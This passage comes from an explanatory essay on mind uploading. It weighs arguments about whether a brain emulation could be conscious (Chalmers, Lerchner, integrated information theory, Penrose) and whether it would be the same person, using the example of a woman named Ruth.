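| 12:00 | 15.0°C | Locked | Left (coin) |
| 12:01 | 15.1°C | Unlocked | Right (push) |
| 12:02 | 15.2°C | Locked | Right (push) |
| 12:03 | 15.3°C | Locked | Left (coin) |
| 12:04 | 15.4°C | Unlocked | |

The labels match the turnstile's behaviour at every step. But suppose the child had tapped the right side at 12:00. A turnstile would have stayed locked, but the rock would still have warmed to 15.1°C, which we labelled "unlocked". If we change that label to "locked", it no longer fits what actually happened.

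Chalmers therefore requires an object to respond correctly to inputs it never received as well as to those it did. This rules out the rock and almost certainly the wall, but a lump of clay that kept a separate dent for every tap could still pass. It would end up in a different state after every possible series of taps, so someone could label all those states to match the turnstile's.

To rule out the clay, Chalmers replaces the simple machine with one whose state is a list of values, one for each of its many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values. A lump of clay isn't organized this way. For an emulation of Ruth's brain, something in the computer would have to correspond to each neuron, and changing one of these counterparts would have to change the right others.

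Chalmers admits that a strange exception remains. If every part of a system kept a record of what all the parts had ever done, someone could label the records to fit any program. Such a system couldn't exist for long. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original length after 100 steps. Chalmers still thinks a good definition should exclude such systems, but he hadn't found one that did.

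His definition may also be too strict. Ordinary computers move data around in memory, so the number representing one of Ruth's neurons might not stay in one place. Chalmers suggests a two-stage account in which the hardware implements one complicated machine and a mathematical rule connects that machine to the emulation. The indirect connection matters because some of the most serious objections to conscious software depend on the claim that the hardware's causal structure cannot belong to the emulation in this way.

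### Inputs that never arrive

Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program on a given run. Chalmers can agree, since he thinks matching one run isn't enough. That leaves the question of why events that never happen should affect what anybody feels.

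Suppose Ruth's copy spends one quiet second watching a sunset. During that second, somebody disables the code that would have handled a ringing phone, and the phone doesn't ring. The computer does exactly what it would have done anyway, so it is hard to believe the copy's experience changes. But if we disable everything the program doesn't use in that second, what remains is more like a recording of Ruth's copy than the copy itself, and few people think recordings have experiences. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made an elaborate argument of this kind in 1989, which Chalmers leaves to discuss separately.

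Kanai and Ma propose counting only possibilities that depend on parts now helping to produce the system's state. The phone code does nothing during the sunset, so losing it wouldn't matter. This proposal is sensible, but it may be hard to apply to a brain. A neuron that stays silent for a second also makes a difference, because its targets would behave differently if it fired.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

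Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, also thinks that computation depends on an interpreter. He works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he doesn't present the argument as his employer's view. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes, such as changes in voltage, are continuous.
2. Computation uses a limited set of distinct symbols.
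3. So somebody has to divide the continuous process into symbols. Lerchner calls this person a mapmaker.
4. A mapmaker must already have experiences.
5. So computation can't be what produces experience in the first place.

Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, never because of its program. He doesn't claim that consciousness needs biology.

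If step 3 is right, the rest of the argument follows quite easily, but the memory in an ordinary computer is a reason to doubt step 3. A typical memory cell settles at either a high voltage or a low one. If a little electrical noise disturbs the voltage, the circuit pulls it back to the nearer level, and the next circuit responds in the same way to any voltage close to that level. This happens whether or not anybody is looking. Engineers design the cell to have two states, but once they have built it, those states are as real as the two positions of a light switch.

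Kanai and Ma turn this into a test. A division between states belongs to the system itself if it matches how the system responds when someone interferes with it. The memory cell passes, but the labels on the warming rock fail because tapping the rock doesn't move it from "locked" to "unlocked".

Lerchner is right that people choose what the symbols stand for. The same numbers in memory could represent the voltages of Ruth's neurons or the prices of shares. But the case for her copy doesn't depend on what anyone takes the numbers to mean. Someone who found the computer running, without knowing its purpose, could in principle discover parts that affected one another as Ruth's neurons did. As Chalmers says, an observer who can choose between several true descriptions of a system still can't make a false one true.

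Lerchner could accept that the pattern is real and still say that experience depends on the physical material, but he would need a separate reason, because the argument about mapmakers doesn't show this. Kanai and Ma's argument also has a gap. They prove only that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, any computer with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost at once from their definitions, but it is useful because critics must then say exactly what an emulation would lack.

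### What integrated information theory measures

Supporters of integrated information theory, or IIT, do have an answer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and works out what properties a physical system would need in order to have such experiences. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the system as a whole affects itself beyond what its parts do separately. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the properties that matter in IIT are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

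A simplified calculation, close to early versions of the theory, shows the idea:

integration = what the whole's present state fixes about its next state − what the parts fix separately

Two switches, A and B, can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. In one device, each switch takes the other's position at every step. The present state of the pair completely determines its next state, so it provides 2 bits of information about that state. A's position alone provides no information about A's next position, because that depends on B, and the same goes for B. The integration is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

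In another device, each switch keeps its own position. The pair again fixes 2 bits, but each switch fixes 1 bit by itself, so the integration is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Treating this device as two separate things loses no information.

In the current theory, Φ takes into account causes as well as effects, and is calculated for the cut through the system that makes the least difference. If influence runs only one way across some cut, Φ is zero, so a system without feedback has no consciousness. When systems overlap, only the one with the most integration is conscious.

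The cerebellum seems to fit integrated information theory. It contains most of the brain's neurons, but people can lose it without losing consciousness, and its circuits work largely in parallel with little feedback between them. The theory also inspired a clinical test that measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, which helps doctors tell whether unresponsive patients are conscious. But a functionalist could also expect consciousness to need widespread communication in the brain, so neither result shows that consciousness depends on Φ.

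### Why a computer could copy Ruth and not feel what she felt

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small circuits that could each work a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. All three go through the same overall sequence of states, but their parts affect one another differently, so their causal structures differ. According to the theory, we can't determine what a system experiences, if anything, from what it does alone.

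Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply this to computers. They compare a simple system of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that is built from the same kind of units and simulates the system perfectly. Under IIT, the two do not have the same experience. They show that this is true whatever the simulated system does, and conclude that a computer might simulate all the neurons in a brain without having the brain's experience.

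The two switches that exchange positions show how this can happen. In the original device, one wire runs from A to B and another from B to A. An ordinary computer simulating the device stores the positions in two memory cells. At each step, a processor reads both cells and writes the values back swapped. The cells are connected only through shared circuits for reading and writing, which would be the same if the computer were running a spreadsheet. The computer gets every position right, but its hardware doesn't reproduce the pattern of cause and effect between the two switches.

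*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably divide into many small parts with hardly any causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran, so any experience in the machine running Ruth's copy would belong to those parts and have nothing to do with Ruth. In *Consciousness*, a 2015 article, Tononi and Christof Koch argue that a simulated brain has no consciousness, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer, because a simulation has no causal power of its own.

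### Criticisms of the theory

The most common complaint about IIT is that no behaviour could confirm what it implies about machines. An engineer can lay out ten steps of the two switches' activity as a row of ten pairs, with each pair passing its positions to the next and none sending anything back. The row gives the same results as the original for those ten steps, but unlike the original it has no feedback, so its Φ is zero. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) makes a general argument of this sort and treats it as a problem for testing the theory.

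In reply to a similar argument, Kanai and Ma say that observers can tell the two designs apart if they are allowed to look inside. Holding switch B on affects every later step of the original device, but getting the same effect in the row would require holding a separate switch in every pair. This is a fair reply, and functionalists will need it too if they think an emulation is conscious but a huge table of stored answers isn't. It shows that the designs differ, but it doesn't show which of them has experiences.

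Another objection is that Φ can be high in things that hardly anybody thinks are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular arrangement of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a thing would be conscious. Schwitzgebel makes the related point in *AI and Consciousness* that IIT may imply that some present AI systems are slightly conscious and that engineers could easily design others with as much consciousness as they liked, even though the theory is often taken to count against machine consciousness.

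*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) turns the gradual replacement argument against IIT. Suppose surgeons replace each of Ruth's neurons with a separate chip, and the chips affect one another as the neurons did. IIT could allow that she is still conscious. Then an engineer moves the work of all the chips onto one conventional computer. Ruth goes on talking about the colours in front of her, but according to IIT she has lost almost all of her experience. Supporters can accept this, because they already hold that two systems can behave alike but differ in experience. Anyone who finds fading qualia hard to believe will find this at least as hard.

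Kanai and Ma question how supporters of IIT choose the parts to measure. If the units are the computer's transistors, its causal structure looks nothing like a brain's. But a useful unit might be a combination of transistors, and the right combinations might interact much as Ruth's neurons do. Supporters could answer that only the level with the most integration counts. Kanai and Ma don't claim to refute that rule, but they see no need to assume it. Without it, a computer could support one experience at the level of its software, whatever was true of its transistors. The main disagreement between IIT and functionalism seems to be over whether to accept this rule.

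Experiments on people have given IIT mixed support. In a large study published in 2025, supporters of IIT and of a rival theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. IIT predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture. The researchers didn't find this, though some other results fitted IIT. The rival theory also failed some of its tests.

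### Whether brain-like chips would do better

Supporters of IIT accept that silicon hardware could be conscious. According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device, meaning electronics built to work like a brain, could be conscious if its connections and activity were similar enough to the brain's, but that a conventional computer running an equivalent emulation would not be.

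A chip described as neuromorphic may not meet this standard. On IBM's TrueNorth, for example, each group of 256 neurons shares a single circuit that updates them one after another. By IIT's standards, that looks more like a small computer than like 256 neurons affecting one another. The theory would favour hardware with a separate physical circuit for every neuron and direct connections between those circuits. For Ruth's brain, that would mean 86 billion circuits and around 10^15 connections, and the machine would have to keep changing its own wiring as she learned.

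### Quantum theories of mind

The physicist Roger Penrose also doubts that a program could be conscious, but on the grounds that the brain does something no program can do. A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their thinking can't consist of following rules. Critics answer that a mathematician can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules govern their own brain.

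Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that the extra ability comes from quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, a tube can be in several quantum states at once until a process involving gravity makes it settle into one, and each such event contributes a moment of experience. The time this takes is about

t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is a gravitational energy that depends on how different the states are. Early versions of the theory had about 40 of these events a second, so the states would have to last 25 milliseconds. The calculation mentioned earlier gave them at most 10^-13 seconds, which is too short by a factor of 250 billion. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute that calculation's assumptions and have worked out much longer times.

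Supporters also point to recent experiments. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took more than a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules help to determine how the gas works, but that could happen without any unusual quantum states, because microtubules also carry supplies around the cell. Another team reported a collective quantum effect in how microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light at room temperature, but nobody has shown that neurons use it for anything. In 2021 physicists working under an Italian mountain reported that they hadn't found the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravity-driven collapse should produce. Penrose has said that his own version doesn't require the radiation.

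Even if the brain uses quantum effects, that alone wouldn't rule out an emulation. An ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, though the time needed grows so fast with the system's size that a large one may be out of reach. Only Penrose's further claim, that the collapse of a quantum state follows no rule a computer could calculate, would make emulation impossible in principle, and there is no direct evidence for it.

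### What each objection rules out

Searle and Lerchner deny that running a program is enough to produce a mind, whatever the hardware. They allow for artificial minds, but the physical machine would have to produce the mind. Penrose and Hameroff also rule out minds made only of software, though a device that used the same physics as the brain might be conscious.

IIT rules out much less. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) places it in the strongest of three classes of objection to digital consciousness. That classification is right for a conventional computer, but under IIT the same emulation might be conscious on hardware with the right physical connections. Ruth could then survive in electronic form, if the copy counted as her, but she could not move to just any computer with room. If Putnam's argument worked, it would show that running a program is too easily done to explain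 why anybody has a mind, but it would not rule out anything in particular.

Penrose's objection is the easiest to test, because it makes a prediction about behaviour. If an emulation on an ordinary computer could do everything Ruth could, including mathematics, her brain evidently didn't need uncomputable physics to do it. A failed emulation would prove much less, since it could have failed because its builders left out something else.

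Searle and Lerchner expect a good enough program to behave perfectly well without a mind, so no behaviour could refute them. Searle says it is an empirical question whether other chemistry could do what brains do, but he doesn't explain how an experimenter would find out.

Experiments can test what IIT predicts about human brains, and good results would give us some reason to trust what it predicts about computers. But they couldn't rule out a rival theory that made the same predictions about every brain and different ones about software. One of IIT's most unusual predictions is very hard to check. According to IIT, a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired. If a surgeon disabled some silent neurons in Ruth's visual cortex, what she saw should change. But no other neuron would receive a different signal, so she would have no way to report the change.

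## Deciding whether the copy is the same person

Even if every objection so far fails, and Ruth's copy is conscious and feels what she would have felt, her husband could still have lost his wife. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same). A good enough scan might make the copy's mind exactly like Ruth's, but whether the copy would be Ruth depends on what it takes for a person to go on existing.

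### Four procedures

Ruth could become software in several ways:

- In a destructive scan, technicians preserve her brain, slice it and image it, and a computer runs the emulation.
- In a harmless scan, which no known technology could perform, a machine records her whole brain without hurting her. She goes home, and the emulation starts up in the laboratory.
- In gradual replacement, surgeons exchange 1% of her brain for equivalent electronics every month for 100 months.
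- In a double start, technicians carry out a destructive scan and run the emulation on two computers at once.

On the bodily view, a person survives only if her living body, or at least her brain, survives. The destructive scan and the double start therefore kill Ruth. After the harmless scan, she is the woman who goes home, and the copy is somebody new. Supporters of this view disagree about gradual replacement. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber points out that if Ruth is a human organism, she could survive with an electronic brain as long as the rest of her body stayed alive. If she is her biological brain, she dies at some point during the 100 months.

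On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives if somebody later has mental states that grew out of hers in the right way. Olson explains that this favours uploading because the copy's mental states would resemble Ruth's and result from them, much as her own mental states today resemble and result from yesterday's. Supporters disagree about which causes count. The wide version accepts any cause, including a scan, so Ruth would survive even if the scan destroyed her brain. The narrow version requires the same brain or other mental hardware to carry her mind throughout, so she would not survive such a scan.

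### Why two copies can't both be Ruth

The double start produces two copies, A and B. Each remembers Ruth's wedding, and on the wide psychological view each has an equally good claim to be her. But if Ruth is both A and B, then A and B are the same person. That can't be right, because A might learn Portuguese while B doesn't, or the operator could delete A and leave B running, and one person can't be both deleted and running.

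Some philosophers add a rule that nobody survives as either of two equal successors. Under this rule, Ruth would survive if technicians started only copy A, but she would have died if they also started copy B in the next room, even though starting B would change nothing about A. If they started B a week after A, it is unclear who A would have been during that week.

On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. This implies that Ruth is the woman who goes home after the harmless scan, but it gives no way to choose between A and B.

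Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, which he called relation R, rather than identity. In one of his examples, surgeons move the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. Some epilepsy patients have survived the removal of one half, so either half might be enough to keep a person alive. Parfit held that the original person isn't identical to either of the resulting people but has relation R to both. If he is right, the double start gives Ruth what she should want from survival, even though neither A nor B is strictly her.

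*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people can become software only if identity is just a matter of patterns, but that wanting to survive for one's own sake makes sense only if identity is something more. Someone who accepts the pattern view may therefore lack the usual reason to upload, which is their own survival. Ruth might still want to upload so that somebody can look after her husband.

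Michael Cerullo, who co-wrote the survey of preservation practitioners described earlier, defends branching identity. He thinks a person's consciousness can divide and continue in both A and B, as long as each has at least half of the original mind's structure. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) presents a similar view based on the difference between a book and its printed copies. Two printed copies are separate objects but the same book. On this view, A and B begin as two instances of one person, with neither being the original or secondary, and become two people as their experiences diverge.

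Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would require minds to be abstract things with many possible instances, like books. But he points out that the leading theories of identity treat a mind as one particular thing, so their supporters can't simply add the possibility of uploading to them. The comparison with books also doesn't settle whether deleting a copy is acceptable. Burning one copy of a novel doesn't harm the novel, but an uploaded copy of a person would presumably object to being deleted. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it would be a death. Others think deletion might sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

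| Procedure | Bodily view | Psychological continuity (wide version) | Parfit | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | Ruth dies | Ruth survives | What matters continues | Ruth continues as the copy |
| Harmless scan | Ruth goes home | Two candidates, so it needs a further rule | What matters continues in both | Ruth continues as both |
| Gradual replacement | Depends on whether she is her organism or her brain | Ruth survives | What matters continues | Ruth continues |
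| Double start | Ruth dies | Neither copy is Ruth, if the view forbids branching | What matters continues in both | Ruth continues as both |

### Chalmers's arguments on each side

Chalmers uses himself as the example. With Ruth in his place, his argument for pessimism is:

1. After a harmless scan, the copy isn't Ruth.
2. If the copy isn't Ruth when her brain survives, it isn't Ruth when the scan destroys her brain.
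3. So Ruth doesn't survive a destructive scan.

The woman who goes home seems to have the better claim to Ruth's house and friends, which supports step 1. Step 2 is plausible because destroying a brain in one room doesn't seem able to change who is in a computer in another, though a closest-continuer theorist would reject this step. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the harmless scan as a division like Parfit's, in which Ruth survives as both the woman and the copy.

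His argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement:

1. Replacing 1% of Ruth's brain with a working equivalent doesn't kill her.
2. So she survives all 100 replacements.
3. She would also survive if they took hours or seconds instead of months.
4. Replacing everything at once is the limit of this series, so she would probably survive that too.

Anyone who rejects step 1 must also reject it when the surgeons replace one neuron at a time. But then the death of a single neuron might kill someone without anyone noticing. Chalmers adds that Ruth could stay awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness, which he considers very strong evidence that she survives.

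A critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that Ruth slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. He thinks pessimists should instead reject step 4, because the half-replaced brains may be what preserves Ruth's identity. Similarly, a ship can survive having all its planks replaced over several years, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

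Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive scanning but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement.

### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy preserve the person or neither does. They compare both with an imaginary procedure, instant replacement, in which a tiny device beside every neuron learns its behaviour and then all the devices take over at once. They assume that scan-and-copy produces exactly the same electronic brain as instant replacement, down to the last atom. Scan-and-copy then differs from instant replacement mainly in where the new brain is, and instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. They see no distance or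 speed at which survival could plausibly turn into death.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that in a scan, a person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that replacing a neuron also moves its job to a device 10 to 100 micrometres away without crossing the space between. For 86 billion neurons, these jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. The total is misleading because each jump is at most 100 micrometres, but Wiley and Koene are right that gradual replacement also involves jumps. Corabi and Schneider can accept this, because they are pessimistic about gradual replacement too. The argument is a problem only for people who accept one procedure and reject the other.

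Gradual replacement would also have to be quite fast. The devices would have to replace about 10,000 neurons per second to finish in 100 days, or a million per second to finish in one day. Wiley and Koene think it would be strange if a faster operation preserved less of Ruth than a slower one when the resulting brain is identical.

Weber answers that speed matters because it affects immanent causation, the extent to which a thing's own earlier states produce its later ones. A tree can survive the slow replacement of its cells, but if all of them changed at once, there would be a new tree. New parts need time to become part of the old thing. In his simplified model, an object has 100 parts, and each new part counts as old after three units of time. If r parts change per unit of time, then once replacement is under way

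share of old parts = (100 − 3r)%

If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the parts are old at any moment. If ten are replaced per unit, 70% are old, and if all are replaced at once, none are. Suppose a device needed a day to become part of Ruth's brain. During a 100-day procedure, about 99% of her brain would count as old at any moment, but by the end of a one-day procedure, almost none of it would.

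This shows that preferring gradual replacement can be consistent. But the model assumes that new parts become old simply by staying in place and working, and nobody knows how long that would take for a device. Weber's examples are also physical objects, and someone who thinks a person is more like a song, which survives being copied from one recording to another, has no reason to care about immanent causation. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual procedure.

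### Just a copy

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini doubts that computers will ever simulate a human brain realistically, or that such a simulation would have a mind like the original's. He argues that even if both were possible, the original person's mind wouldn't survive in the computer. Brenner (2024) also doubts that copying mental states could move anyone into a computer, whatever kind of thing a person is.

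People often argue that an upload would be just a copy by imagining a scan that leaves the original person unharmed. After the scan, "you" would still be looking out of your old eyes. Wiley, who cites Piccinini as an example of this use of "copy", objects that calling only the original "you" assumes the answer. The copy would look out of its new eyes and report that the procedure had worked. Survival also doesn't require a continuous sense of place, since a child who falls asleep in a car and wakes up in bed is still the same child.

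Wiley is right that neither person's experience can settle the question, but a pessimist doesn't have to rely on experience. The woman who goes home has the brain Ruth had that morning, and the copy doesn't. On the bodily view, having that brain is enough to make her Ruth.

### Whether something in a brain can't be copied

So far, all the puzzles have assumed that technicians can copy whatever makes Ruth who she is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has asked whether quantum physics might prevent this. Under the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copies two states, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a blend of the two, and quantum rules require a blend of inputs to produce the same blend of outputs. Leaving out the constants:

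what the machine produces: 0 + 1 → 00 + 11

what a true copy would be: (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

The results differ, so the machine fails on the blend. If Ruth's identity depended on states like this, nobody could create both A and B, and the puzzle of two Ruths would never arise. She might still survive a transfer, because a quantum state can be moved if the process destroys it in the original. But the usual destructive scan, which slices and images a chemically fixed brain, wouldn't transfer such states, so she wouldn't survive it.

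Aaronson offers this as a speculation. The main difficulty, as with Penrose and Hameroff's theory, is that delicate quantum states probably vanish almost at once in a warm brain. If Ruth had to keep exactly the same states to survive, she wouldn't survive for more than a moment. For the idea to work, some states would have to last much longer and make a difference to who she is, and nobody has found any that do.

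### What philosophers and practitioners think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. About 54% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards death, and just over a quarter chose survival. Only some of the survey's 1,785 respondents answered this question.

Philosophers in the same survey were more evenly divided over a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 40.1% called this death and 35.2% called it survival. Doubts about whether software can be conscious may explain some of the difference, since the teletransporter produces a living body.

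The answers also depend on people's theories of identity. In the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, those who held a psychological view favoured surviving the teletransporter over dying in it by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

People who work in brain preservation are more hopeful. Of the 22 practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 survey, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival with continuous experience. Five (23%) leaned the other way, and one was unsure. The researchers had invited 46 people. The field's optimism may have affected this answer too.

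### What depends on the answer

Someone who is about to die has little to lose from a destructive scan except money, but a healthy person has much more to lose. Suppose Ruth expects to live another 40 years, and her copy could run for 400. If she cares only about how many years she lives, she should choose the scan only if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the copy works, is conscious and is her. If she gives the copy a 50% chance of working, a 50% chance of being conscious if it works, and a 50% chance of being her if it is conscious, the combined chance is 12.5%. But she shouldn't rely on this calculation, because a company could make a 0.1% chance look good enough by promising 40,000 years.

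Someone considering uploading couldn't find out whether she would survive it by asking people who had already been uploaded. One practitioner told McKenzie and colleagues that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic. It would say so whether or not the original person had survived.

The answer also affects what instructions people should leave for their preserved brains. Chalmers imagines technicians making better and better uploads from one brain before reactivating it. A pessimist, who thinks an upload would not be the same person, would want them to keep the brain whole for as long as reactivation was possible, while an optimist could let them slice it as soon as a good scan was available.

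Property is easier to deal with than survival. If the law allowed software to own things, Ruth could leave her house to the copy in her will, just as she could leave it to a niece, even if the copy wasn't Ruth. After a harmless scan, most people would probably say that the woman who went home still owned the house, though Chalmers notes that this is less clear if Ruth survives equally as both the woman and the copy.

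Debts and promises are harder to assign. If debts ended with a destructive scan, a borrower could escape a loan by uploading. If A and B each owed the full amount, the lender could collect twice. According to UC Santa Barbara, people in a study led by the psychologist John Protzko disagreed about whether obligations such as debts follow a mind that leaves its body. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* applies the distinction between a book and its copies to legal and moral responsibility. On an account like this, a court might hold both A and B responsible for a fraud that Ruth committed before the scan. It could also divide her savings between them, but not her marriage, because her husband agreed to marry only one person.
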